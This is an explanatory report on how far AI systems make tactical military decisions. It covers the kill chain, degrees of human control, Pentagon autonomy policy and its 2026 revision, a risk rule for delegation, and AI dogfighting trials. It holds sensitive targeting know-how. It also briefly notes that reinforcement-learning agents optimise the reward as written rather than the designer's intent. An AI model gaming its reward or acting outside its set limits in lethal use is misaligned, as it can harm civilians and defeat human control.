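# How Far AI Systems Can Make Tactical Decisions Without Human Intervention

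## Tactical decisions and how they are made

A tactical decision is a choice made within a single engagement or local operation, such as which target to attack, when, and with which force. An engagement is one use of force against a target, from detection to the assessment of the result. For most of history, soldiers, pilots and ships' officers made these choices themselves. In the 1980s the US military fielded air defence systems that could fire on incoming missiles automatically. Since then, armed forces have given machines more of the steps that lead up to an attack, recently using artificial intelligence (AI). This is called delegation, which means giving a machine, within set limits, a step of a decision that a person would otherwise take.

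Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. A strategic decision concerns the aims of a war and whether to fight it at all, as when Napoleon chose to invade Russia. An operational decision arranges forces across a campaign, as when a headquarters settles which few hundred targets its aircraft will strike in three days' time and which tankers will refuel them. A tactical decision is made at the lowest level, close to the fighting, as when a US aircrew and the soldiers directing it attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts both the invasion and the hospital strike among the mistakes of human commanders, which is relevant when judging AI systems. Tactical decisions can also have strategic effects. NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was a single strike, but it set off a diplomatic crisis.

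### One engagement, step by step

Air forces attack targets on two timetables. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead on targets they already know about. Unplanned targets are handled through "dynamic targeting", in which the staff may have only minutes to deal with a fleeting target. The staff does essentially the same work on both timetables.

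The sequence that soldiers call the kill chain has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the names of the first four to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. The line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The US Army uses a different list (decide, detect, deliver, assess), but according to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, projects to automate targeting largely follow the six-step version.

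Suppose a surveillance drone's camera shows a pickup truck on a dirt road, with something long under a tarpaulin in the back. The truck is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour towards a village six kilometres away, so it will be among houses in nine minutes. Both rocket crews and farmers carrying irrigation pipe use trucks like this in the district. The timings below are also hypothetical, since the Air Force publication doesn't specify how long each step should take.

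The find step takes seconds. An analyst watching the drone's video decides whether this truck deserves a closer look, based on one camera view, the commander's priorities and the intelligence staff's earlier estimate of where launchers might appear. Taking a closer look at a farmer's truck wastes a minute, but overlooking a launcher is a more serious mistake.

To fix the truck, the staff must establish what it is and exactly where it is, which takes about two or three minutes. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent. The truck's type is easy to identify, but the staff must judge its allegiance and intent from the tarpaulin, the driver's behavior, and whether anyone fired rockets from this road in the morning. They may take a second sensor off another job to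 find out. They also estimate how long the truck will remain open to attack, which here is the time left before it reaches the village.

Tracking continues alongside the other steps until the weapon lands. Someone has to decide which sensor stays on a truck, and whether the truck that comes out from under the trees is the one that went in. If the staff lose the truck, they go back to the fix step, and possibly to the find step.

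In the target step, people decide whether to attack and with what. It can be the longest of the six steps, and in this example it takes four of the nine minutes. The staff check the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may shoot), the law of war and the list of places nobody may strike. They estimate the damage to anything nearby, see which aircraft are close enough and have the fuel and the right weapon, and ask for approval from whoever has the authority to give it. A minute's delay may be the difference between proposing a small missile on open road and proposing a large bomb at the edge of the village.

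In the engage step, the staff confirm again that the truck is hostile and send the order, which the operator must receive and understand. This takes about a minute, including the missile's flight, and is the last chance to stop the attack, for example if a motorcycle carrying two people has just pulled up beside the truck.

Assessment starts at impact and lasts from minutes to days. It covers whether the missile hit, whether there was a launcher under the tarpaulin, whether anyone else was hurt, and whether the target needs a second strike.

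Two features of this sequence matter for automation. First, an early error carries through to the later steps. If the analyst mistakes pipe for rockets at the fix step, every later step can go perfectly and a farmer will still be killed. Second, the steps merge when one platform can do several of them. The U.S. Air Force observes that when the aircraft that detects a target is also armed, find and fix can happen almost at once, and target and engage can follow without a lengthy approval process. A weapon with its own camera and software compresses the sequence further and removes the crew. The same publication lists the risks of haste, including friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and breaches of the law of war. Commanders are expected to weigh all of these against the risk of losing the target, a trade-off that predates the use of AI.

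### Who can stop an attack

Writers on military AI describe the human role as in, on or out of the loop. When a person is in the loop, someone must approve each attack. For example, software draws a box around a rocket truck, and an officer presses a button to approve the strike. When a person is on the loop, the system attacks unless someone stops it. The officer might see a ten-second countdown, during which he or she can cancel the strike. When people are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the system is launched. An example is a drone with no radio link that has been sent to hit rocket trucks on a particular road.

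The landmine is the crudest out-of-the-loop weapon. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, points out in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that a mine cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall. The Israeli Harpy drone is more discriminating, and since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters without human help.

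The operator's place in the loop is often a setting rather than a fixed property of the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. Legal and policy definitions of autonomous weapons divide these categories more finely. The human role can also differ from step to step within one engagement. For example, an officer may approve every strike while nobody reviews the thousands of vehicles that the software assessed and did not select.

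The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" from the doctrine and interprets it as a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. This interpretation is plausible, but the Pentagon has not released the text, and "actions" could mean anything from turning a camera to firing a missile.

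### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve or reject. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the difference is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it.

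The best-known decision-support system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it takes in 179 live data feeds, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*. Users pick out a target on one screen, choose a way to strike it and pass the order on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a 20-person team of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison of staff size doesn't show whether the smaller team chose better or worse targets.

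Maven is officially only an advisory system, but once a person has approved a target, it sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit. *Special Report*, an article by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, describes Palantir software that can run automatically up to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. That approval is the only human step in such an attack. The system merely speeds up a human decision if the soldier has examined the target carefully, but it is close to an autonomous weapon if the soldier approves whatever appears.

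A weapon can be called autonomous even if a person fires it. In July 2026, the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* places it among autonomous weapons. But if a gunner pulls the trigger after Bullfrog aims, there is still a person in the loop.

If a self-acting weapon is tolerable, it is because of its operating limits, which set the target types, area, time and number of attacks within which it may act by itself. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons proposed limits of this sort in April 2026. According to JURIST's summary, states should confine a weapon to a defined perimeter, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and be able to deactivate it in time. For the rocket truck, a commander might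 allow no more than two attacks, before noon, on the open stretch of road, and only on vehicles with a visible launcher, which would rule out a truck with its load under a tarpaulin.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest systems use fixed rules. Engineers write conditions for the machine to check, such as treating an object as a missile if it exceeds a certain speed, is heading for the ship and sends no friendly identification signal. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s worked this way, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that they could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched that mode on. Such rules can cover every step from find to engage if the targets are easy to distinguish from everything else, as missiles mostly are. Nobody has written a rule for determining whether a tarpaulin covers rockets or irrigation pipe, and in cases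 the engineers did not foresee, the system still applies its rules, whether or not the result is appropriate.

Image-recognition networks learn from examples instead of following written rules. Developers show a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, many images that people have labelled, and adjust the numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network then draws boxes around objects in new video frames and gives each a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". Users choose a score threshold; lowering it catches more real targets but raises more false alarms. The networks are used in the find, fix and track steps. In some drones they also provide terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone through the last seconds of the engage step. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates Maven to 2017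 and describes its first purpose as sorting material with computer vision. A network of this kind can label a pickup correctly without helping users determine the driver's allegiance, which may not be visible in the picture.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over millions of simulated attempts, training shifts it towards the actions with the highest expected total reward. In air combat, a designer might give points for getting behind the opponent and take them away for hitting the ground. The method suits problems where timing and movement matter and a simulator can supply the practice, so its natural uses are in track (keeping a sensor on a moving target) and engage (manoeuvring, or dividing targets among several aircraft). One weakness is that training optimises for the reward as written,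 which may differ from what the designer wanted. Another is that the agent has practised only in the simulator's version of the world.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* includes an unnamed official's account of their use in the target step. Staff give a model a list of possible targets, the model ranks them, taking into account where aircraft are and what the mission is for, and people review the ranking. Some companies want models to also propose courses of action, which are plans setting out a unit's tasks, timing and allocation of forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think models could also speed up the processing of mission reports and damage assessments in the assess step. A language model works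 from what others have found and written down, so if the truck is listed as a rocket launcher, the model will probably rank it as one.

Real systems combine these methods. Maven now pairs image recognition with language models, and a drone may fly by fixed rules until an image-recognition network takes control for the dive.

### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of armed conflict, applies to every attack, whatever software is involved. Three of its rules govern targeting. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets: fighters, military objects, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. If the men in the truck are farmers, nobody may attack them. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An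 attack on a real launcher on an empty road would easily meet this rule, but an attack on the same launcher beside a full school would almost certainly violate it. Cases in between require weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no agreed unit for comparing them. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose the weapon and the moment that spare civilians most, and to call off the attack if the facts change, as they do when the motorcycle draws level.

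All three duties fall on people. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST, finds no rule of IHL that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines". It is harder to say whether a machine could apply the rules itself, and proportionality is the hardest case.

### The question in its exact form

An assessment of whether AI can make tactical decisions needs to specify which steps a given system would take, its operating limits, its error rate, and the human alternative. A network that finds trucks well may be useless at judging what they carry, and a weapon that is safe over open sea may be dangerous near a village. A system can attack the wrong people or let real launchers escape, and adjusting it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Its performance should be compared with what people could do in the same conditions, not with that of a perfect officer who has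 an afternoon to think. The alternative may be a tired analyst with nine minutes to judge whether a truck is carrying a launcher or, in some places, no analyst at all because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

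## When a weapon counts as deciding for itself

A machine decides for itself when its output settles a question that people left open and takes effect without anyone having to confirm it. Autonomy in this sense applies to each decision separately, not to the machine as a whole. If an officer selects a rocket truck as the target and a drone works out its own route there, the drone is autonomous in navigation but not in target selection.

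A practical test is to ask what was still undecided after the last thing a person did before the weapon struck. If an officer pointed to one truck, the weapon only had to fly to it. If the officer ordered an attack on any rocket truck on a certain road before noon, the software still had to pick the truck.

Automation is a broader idea that covers any task a machine does in place of a person, including tasks whose outcome people fixed beforehand. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that a planner typed in is highly automated, but the planner chose the target. Engineers disagree about where automation becomes autonomy, and some reserve "autonomy" for systems that can handle situations their designers didn't specify. The test above doesn't depend on that distinction, since a gun that follows fixed rules can still pick which missile to shoot at.

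Remote operation concerns where the people are. A drone's crew may sit thousands of kilometres away and still decide every attack. Intelligence concerns how hard a problem the machine can solve. A language model that drafts a good plan for a brigade solves a much harder problem than a landmine does, but if an officer has to approve the plan, the officer makes the decision.

### Ten levels and four functions

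In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, but writers on weapons still use the scale. Paraphrased from its best-known version, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
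| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

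A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Bullfrog, the Marine Corps' anti-drone gun, is at about level 5 when a gunner pulls the trigger, and so is the Maven targeting software when an officer approves a strike. But Bullfrog's gunner may be able to look up and see the drone, while the officer may know the target only through data that Maven has collected and labelled. If the label is wrong, the officer is much less likely to notice than the gunner would be.

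In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They rated four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For the rocket truck, these would be pointing the camera; labelling the vehicle and predicting when it reaches the village; choosing to strike it with a small missile; and aiming and steering the missile. They advised caution about automating decisions where mistakes could have serious consequences, even if the machine gathers and analyses information reliably.

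A single rating is enough for someone who wants to know whether a person must act before a weapon fires, or who authorised the attack. They need the rating for only one function, and averaging it with the other three would hide it. Four separate ratings are better for finding where an error could enter. The 2000 model also keeps the older scale, using its ten levels to rate the deciding function.

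Both schemes leave out the weapon's operating limits and how well a person reviews a target before approving it. A level 10 weapon that can fire only for ten minutes over empty sea may endanger fewer people than a level 6 weapon above a town. A weapon is at level 5 whether the officer studies the target for twenty minutes or approves it at once.

### The Pentagon's definition

The US military has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target rather than by levels of autonomy.

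A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. As long as a person keeps control over which targets it attacks, it may do most of the kill chain by itself, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing its shot and homing in.

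The first definition concerns what a weapon can do, and the second what people intend it to do. Some drones, such as Anduril's Altius, fit both definitions. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on whether people choose to let a system act. For approval purposes, the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

Designers must build all these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. A commander who understands the weapon, the area and the likely traffic may exercise this judgment hours before the weapon fires, when deciding whether to launch it.

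The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or request further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which leaves the Pentagon to decide how many are acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

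Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve the design before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve the weapon before fielding. A major change to the algorithms, targets or environment can trigger a new review.

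Several groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
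- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel.

The policy therefore does not ban autonomous weapons built to attack people, but they have to go through the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need. Under the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

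Even officers have misread the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said it required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says he was "simply wrong". The directive has no such rule, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Just Security interprets US policy as not currently authorising the military to use fully autonomous weapons for offence, but the Pentagon hasn't said so directly.

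### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 revision was modest. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged. A larger revision may be under way. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that.

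The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one, and the public cannot tell what the revision changes. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues within the same 90 days, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

The memorandum gives only general clues about what the new directive will say. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to ensure that the technology is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't define an autonomous weapon or mention the requirement of appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The new directive could be looser than the old one or much the same,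 depending on which of the memorandum's aims the drafters stress.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, expected continuity. He told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update and that it made sense for policy to keep up with technology. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried, warning in a letter of 12 June that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that an ally would close its bases to US forces.

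Congress may write some of the directive's testing requirements into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing them by itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would do this and also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill refers to human judgment, but it too doesn't say what that involves.

The definition of "fully autonomous" also matters to companies, because it determines how much their restrictions on such weapons cover. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

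### Testing the definition on hard cases

A landmine explodes without anyone's approval, possibly years after a soldier laid it. By the test of the last human act, nearly everything about the victim was still undecided. The directive excludes mines from its scope, but this is better understood as a matter of policy than as a consequence of its definition. The directive equates selecting a target with identifying one, and a pressure plate identifies nothing, so the definition could be read to exclude a mine that kills whoever steps on it. However, the same reading would count a mine that listened for tank engines and ignored cars as autonomous, and so would exempt the less discriminating weapon.

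The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it searches for objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, tracks them and fires, though the crew can stop it. It uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but it's still autonomous because the crew switch on the mode without knowing which missile will come. It needs no senior review when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. That exemption is sensible as long as almost nothing else near the ship behaves like a missile.

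Homing missiles are harder to classify. Suppose a crew fires one at a warship 90 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile takes six minutes to arrive, during which the warship can move more than five kilometres. The missile flies to the area, switches on its seeker and locks on to a ship without human involvement. The directive still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the missile. In open ocean, it is reasonable to expect the seeker to find only the selected target. In a strait full of ferries, the same missile might have several ships in view, and its software would in effect be choosing between them.

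A drone whose operator picks a target before the radio link fails is semi-autonomous for the same reason. If the operator has marked the rocket truck and jamming cuts the link two kilometres out, terminal guidance only carries out that choice. The 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its link from attacking anything an authorised operator hadn't selected. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 version instead excludes any weapon with a mode intended for autonomous use. The weak point is tracking, because if the truck passes under trees and the drone locks on to a different truck on the other side, the software has in practice picked the target. The directive would call this an unintended engagement, and the drone would still be semi-autonomous.

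A drone sent to destroy any tank of a particular model within a ten-kilometre square is autonomous. The directive is unusually clear that a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a particular model of tank does not. The commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but not which tanks the drone will attack, or whether it should attack one parked beside a clinic.

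Just Security describes an in-between case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could have travelled ten kilometres in any direction, so the drones would have to search a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. The commander selected a specific group, but a drone has no obvious way to tell that group's tanks from any others in the circle. The more time passes and the further the tanks spread, the closer the order comes to "attack any tank here". The directive sets no limit on how old the sighting of a target group may be or how far the group may have dispersed.

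In the last case, software proposes 40 targets and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, which is a second and a half per target. Under the definition, an operator has selected every target, so the weapons that strike them are semi-autonomous. The definition sets no minimum time and doesn't require the officer to have looked at any evidence. A critic could argue that the approval falls short of appropriate human judgment, and that the officer's screen didn't support the "informed and appropriate decisions" that the directive requires a weapon's controls to support. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so its rules on testing and controls don't apply to the targeting software if it isn't part of a weapon.

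### Is targeting software part of the weapon?

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written in response to the June memorandum, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out that the Pentagon's definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, yet people apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the explosion. They think the definition should cover any agent that meets the same test, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands munitions.

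Their main evidence is from Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drones and uses hundreds of thousands of them every month. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. Software called Delta connects Ukraine's drones and sensors, and Bondar and Mande expect such software to eventually make decisions across the whole kill chain. They also argue that the memorandum supports their view, since it treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires AI systems in general to be controllable. In the same paper, they urge the US military to build such software and start experimenting with autonomy now.

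The evidence shows that this software is important, but not that it already chooses targets by itself. According to the paper itself, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike still involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. The scope of the proposed definition is also unclear. Read strictly, it would exclude Maven and the 40-target list, because a person still approves the strikes. But Bondar and Mande add that it would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a program that only schedules surveillance flights.

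In the Just Security article, Noah Tan argues for smaller changes. Tan would keep the basic categories and have the Pentagon use cases like the scattered tanks to explain how tightly a commander must define a specific target group. Tan also wants the update to settle which categories newer products belong in. Scale AI, for instance, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Tan accepts that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of systems than in any single weapon, so the disagreement with Bondar and Mande is mostly about whether to rewrite the definition or clarify how it applies.

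The narrower approach works better for weapons that exist today, because officers and testers can apply a rule about target groups immediately. It does little about software that influences a decision without formally making it. Widening the definition could help with such software, though perhaps less than supporters hope. If the Pentagon treated Maven and the artillery it directs as one weapon, human approval would make the combination semi-autonomous. The software would then be subject to the directive's rules on testing and controls but still exempt from senior review. Software that selected targets on its own would need that review, and might need it again after each substantial change to its algorithms. If developers update the software constantly, this could lead to long delays or reviews that nobody takes seriously.

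The Pentagon could also regulate targeting software without calling it a weapon. Gallego's letter asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems. It also asks which staff are responsible for limiting civilian harm from all three. A testing rule covering all three would apply to the software behind the 40-target list, even though an officer had approved every target.

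## Speed and the case for not waiting for a human

A ship's crew switches its Phalanx gun to automatic because nobody on board could approve each shot in time. Supporters of military AI apply the same reasoning to many other decisions. In full, the argument is:

1. Some decisions fall due before a person can make them, or after the weapon has lost its link to that person.
2. In the time available, a machine decides at least as well as a person would.
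3. No slower alternative is acceptable.
4. So people should delegate the decision to the machine.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold for the same decision. The argument fails when the evidence for each premise comes from a different case, for example when missile defence is used to show that time is short, a dogfight is used to show that the machine is skilled, and the decision in question is whether to bomb a pickup truck.

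### How little time there is

A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship arrives in 100 seconds at 900 kilometres an hour, and in 25 seconds at four times that speed. An officer might manage to approve one shot in 25 seconds, but not to check eight missiles arriving together.

Close air combat is faster still. In a 2023 test, two fighters flew at each other nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. Human pilots have fought at such distances for decades because they train their reactions and decide beforehand most of what they will do, so a short deadline doesn't by itself mean people can't make the decision.

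Most targeting is much slower. The staff tracking the suspected rocket truck had nine minutes and spent four deciding whether to attack and with what. Software that looked up the no-strike list and found the nearest suitable aircraft could save some of those minutes and still leave the decision to an officer. It therefore makes sense to check how people spend the time before concluding that they are too slow.

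A lost link is a different problem, because the operator may have plenty of time but no way to send an answer. This is common where jamming is heavy, as in Ukraine. It matters most if the operator hadn't yet picked a target, since the drone must then choose one itself or not attack.

### A rule for comparing the risks

Acting at once and waiting both carry risks, which a simple rule can compare. Delegate if:

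(machine error rate − human error rate) × cost of a wrong attack < chance of losing by waiting × cost of that loss

The rule compares the expected losses from delegating and from waiting. If a commander delegates, the expected loss is the machine's error rate times the harm from a wrong attack. If the commander waits for a human decision, it is the human error rate times the same harm, plus the expected loss from the delay. Delegating therefore has the lower expected loss when the expected harm from the machine's additional errors is smaller than the expected loss from the delay.

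Suppose the machine attacks the wrong target in 5% of cases and a person does so in 1%, and each wrong attack does 100 units of harm. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The machine's extra errors add an average of 4 units of harm per case (4% of 100).

| Case (invented numbers) | Cost of the machine's extra errors | Cost of waiting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
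| Incoming missile | 4 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | Delegate |
| Suspect truck | 4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | Wait |

The machine should make the missile decision even though its error rate is four percentage points higher than the person's. Its error rate is the same for the truck, but there it would have to fall below 2% before delegation made sense.

The answer for the missile can also change if the ship is under a busy air route, where a wrong attack could bring down an airliner. If that harm is scored at 5,000, the machine's extra errors add 200 in expected harm, twice as much as waiting does. Operating limits matter because allowing the automatic mode only where no airliners fly makes the worst mistakes much less likely, even if the software doesn't improve.

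The rule also gives a wrong answer in the missile example. With the original numbers, a machine that attacked the wrong thing every time would still pass, since 99% of 100 is less than 100, even though it would never stop a missile. The simple version of the rule assumes that delegating removes the danger completely. A more careful version counts only the part of the danger that the machine removes, so a gun that stops six missiles in ten is worth 60 here, not 100.

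Other problems are harder to solve with arithmetic. The human error rate has to be that of a person under the same time pressure. Errors may also come in batches, because a hundred guns running the same software can all make the same mistake at around the same time, which a hundred gunners are less likely to do. Someone has to decide how much a civilian's life is worth relative to a ship. The law limits that choice, since no expected gain makes it lawful to aim at civilians. Failing the rule can show that a delegation is a bad idea, but passing it isn't enough to make the delegation acceptable.

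### Learning to dogfight in a simulator

Much of the public evidence that machines can match people at speed comes from air combat and drone racing, where software and people have competed directly. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s at close range. Heron Systems won, and Lockheed Martin came second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Lockheed Martin team built its entry with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

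The simulator gave the agent the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Fifty times a second, the agent set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a two-degree cone extending from the opponent's nose, though neither aircraft fired anything. The damage was greater at short range. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost. If both survived for five minutes, the bout was a draw.

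An untrained agent rarely gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so a reward for damage alone would have taught it very little. With advice from fighter pilots, the team added smaller rewards for getting into a good position, such as pointing the nose at the opponent or closing in from behind. The agent lost points for flying too low or getting so close that it might overshoot.

The team trained three flying programs, each with a different mixture of these rewards. One tried to settle behind the opponent, where it could not be shaken off. Another took the most damaging shots, even if they left it open to a counterattack. The last was more cautious and tried to hold a scoring position. A separate program chose which of the three should fly and could switch ten times a second.

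The agent first trained against easy opponents with scripted behaviour. Once it was winning more than half its bouts, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent, and matched it more often with those it had difficulty beating. The flying programs took up to a month to train, and the program that chose between them up to a week.

The finished agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, partly by taking aggressive shots from head on. Five bouts against one pilot is a small sample, although an evenly matched pilot would lose all five only about 3% of the time. The agent won 191 and lost 57 of 300 test bouts against an early version of itself and two of its own flying programs. Those bouts started from a mixture of good and bad positions.

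Pope and colleagues also found that the same program, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one in a million, and over thousands of decisions they sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the problem shows that a skilled agent can be sensitive to things that no pilot would notice.

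### From the simulator to real fighters

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The first AI flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator's results.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. By then the team had made 21 test flights, according to Defense One (2024), and two pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft for safety. The software flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally the nose-to-nose passes that TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time, but the U.S. Air Force says they never had to during the dogfights.

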